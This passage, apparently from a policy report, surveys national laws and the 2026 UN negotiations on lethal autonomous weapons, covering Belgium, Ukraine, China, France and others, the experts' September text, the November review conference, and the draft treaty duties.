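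The government's plans for wider use have meanwhile become more specific. Its defence review of June 2025 planned a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion, to connect sensors and weapons so that forces can strike faster. It also described a future army made up of about 20 per cent crewed vehicles, 40 per cent reusable drones and similar platforms, and the rest munitions and one-way drones. The government still defines the human role only as whatever is appropriate to the context.

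### Belgium

In July 2018 Belgium's Chamber of Representatives adopted a resolution asking the government to work for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and to keep the Belgian armed forces from using them. Such a resolution expresses the chamber's wishes but creates no offence, and a later government can depart from it without asking Parliament.

Belgium has gone further with other weapons, banning anti-personnel mines by statute in 1995, two years before the international treaty against them, and cluster munitions in 2006. Legislators could define those weapons by how they are built. A similar statute for fully autonomous weapons is harder to write, because such a weapon may be physically identical to a supervised one and differ only in its software settings.

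The resolution's main effect has been diplomatic. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Belgium, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the campaign for a binding treaty in November 2026.

The European Parliament adopted its own resolution in September 2018, calling for negotiations on a legally binding ban. The resolution couldn't bind the member states' armies either. But the Parliament shares the power to pass EU funding laws, and the Defence Fund's exclusion became law less than three years later.

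### Ukraine

Ukraine has used its legal powers mainly to get more drones to the front. In 2023 the government cut taxes on imported drone parts and let manufacturers earn higher profits on state contracts. In 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of the armed forces. The new branch resembles the robotics command proposed in the US Senate, though Ukraine created it during a war.

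Ukraine appears to have no statute on how much control a person must have over an autonomous weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Many of the drones Ukraine uses are still semi-autonomous.

Ukrainian commanders still face legal limits. Ukraine has ratified the 1977 protocol, so it must review new weapons, and its forces must spare civilians whatever software they use. Those duties are hard to carry out when engineers change a drone's software every few weeks. A country that is short of soldiers also has less reason than Belgium to restrict its own use of autonomous weapons while its enemy is free to automate.

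### China, India, Israel and France

China's policy shows how a government can support a ban that would restrict very little. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features. They are lethal, need no human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with an off switch would lack one of these features, so China could support a ban on such weapons and still build most of the drones that other states worry about.

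India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The next year its defence ministry published a non-binding framework for testing whether military AI is trustworthy. Israel has opposed a new treaty and says existing law is enough. Neither country has ratified the 1977 protocol, so its Article 36 does not require them to review new weapons.

In 2021 the ethics committee of France's defence ministry rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation outside any chain of command. It accepted "partially autonomous" ones, which carry out lethal tasks within limits that a commander sets. The loitering munition over the valley would probably pass this test.

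### The experts' report of September 2026

The UN talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Fourteen sponsors proposed a complete draft protocol on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The members instead told a group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument".

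The group finished on the night of 4 September 2026, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by its operator.

This wording depends on what a weapon can do rather than how a unit uses it, which settles a question that American drafters have left open.

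It also raises a new problem, which Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The final text covers components "operating together", which could include a distant sensor or an analysis program that sometimes supplies a weapon with data. States might then have to review such software under Article 36 as if it were part of a weapon. The group's chair said the change did not alter the meaning. But if Sari's broad reading is right, the text could apply to a program like Maven whenever it supplies data to an autonomous weapon.

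The experts also agreed that human judgment and control are needed to comply with the law. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, which removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable from the final version. Removing the references to design and development matters most for national law, because a weapon's designers decide whether anyone can supervise it later.

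Some governments also limited what they were agreeing to. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. At a preparatory meeting a few days later, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but said each state should choose the form of that control. Austria warned against letting every country follow its own approach and interpretation.

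### The November review conference

The members met again from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority (70) of the convention's 128 members. In November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count rose to 98, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures are not quite comparable, because JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

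The majority did not get its mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative whether or not one shares that position. The proposed "protocol" first became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

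The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. This is a small advance on the previous mandate, under which the group was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument rather than a whole text, also "without prejudging" its nature (United Nations, 2025).

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Either country can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

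### What a treaty would ask of national law

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft of the elements dated 18 December 2025, is the fullest public guide to the likely content. The experts changed parts of it before September, so it shows the kind of duties a treaty might contain but not their final wording.

| Duty in the December 2025 draft | Verb | What a country would probably need |
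|---|---|---|
| Not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Shall | Procurement and export rules that also bind companies |
| Review new weapons, and changes that significantly affect targeting | Should | A review office that sees software updates |
| Limit targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Should | Orders and training for commanders |
| Make weapons possible to deactivate, or able to destroy or disable themselves | Should | A design standard |
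| Test weapons realistically and reduce automation bias | Should | Testers, test ranges and exercises |
| Prevent and suppress violations | Must | Criminal and disciplinary law |
| Investigate incidents that may have broken the law | Must | Investigators and a reporting system |

A state that ignored a "shall" or a "must" would break the treaty, while "should" normally expresses a recommendation. Most of the measures that would give an operator real control use "should".

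Even if the draft's measures were binding, they would permit a good deal. The loitering munition in the valley was limited to one type of target, a fixed area and 30 minutes. If it also had a cap on the number of attacks and destroyed itself when the time ran out, it would satisfy most of the draft's measures on control. Nobody could recall it after the link failed, but the draft allows self-destruction as an alternative to a stop command. Senator Schiff's bill would probably forbid the same strike.

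The draft's duty to suppress violations resembles a provision in the CCW's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996. That protocol goes further because it expressly mentions legislation and requires penal sanctions for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. If negotiators copied those words, each member would have to ensure that its criminal law covered such cases. The United Kingdom passed separate acts to carry out the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, with prison sentences for people who make or use the banned weapons.

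A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it before the President could ratify it. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. No single country had a veto in those negotiations. The largest military powers stayed out of both treaties. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

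A treaty banning certain autonomous weapons could make them ineligible for European Defence Fund support without any new EU legislation. Article 10(6) also bars the fund from supporting weapons whose use, development or production international law prohibits, and EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* reproduces a passage from the original proposal under which eligibility should follow "developments in international law". But the fund ends in December 2027, a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish, so this will work only if the EU repeats the rule in the law governing any successor fund.
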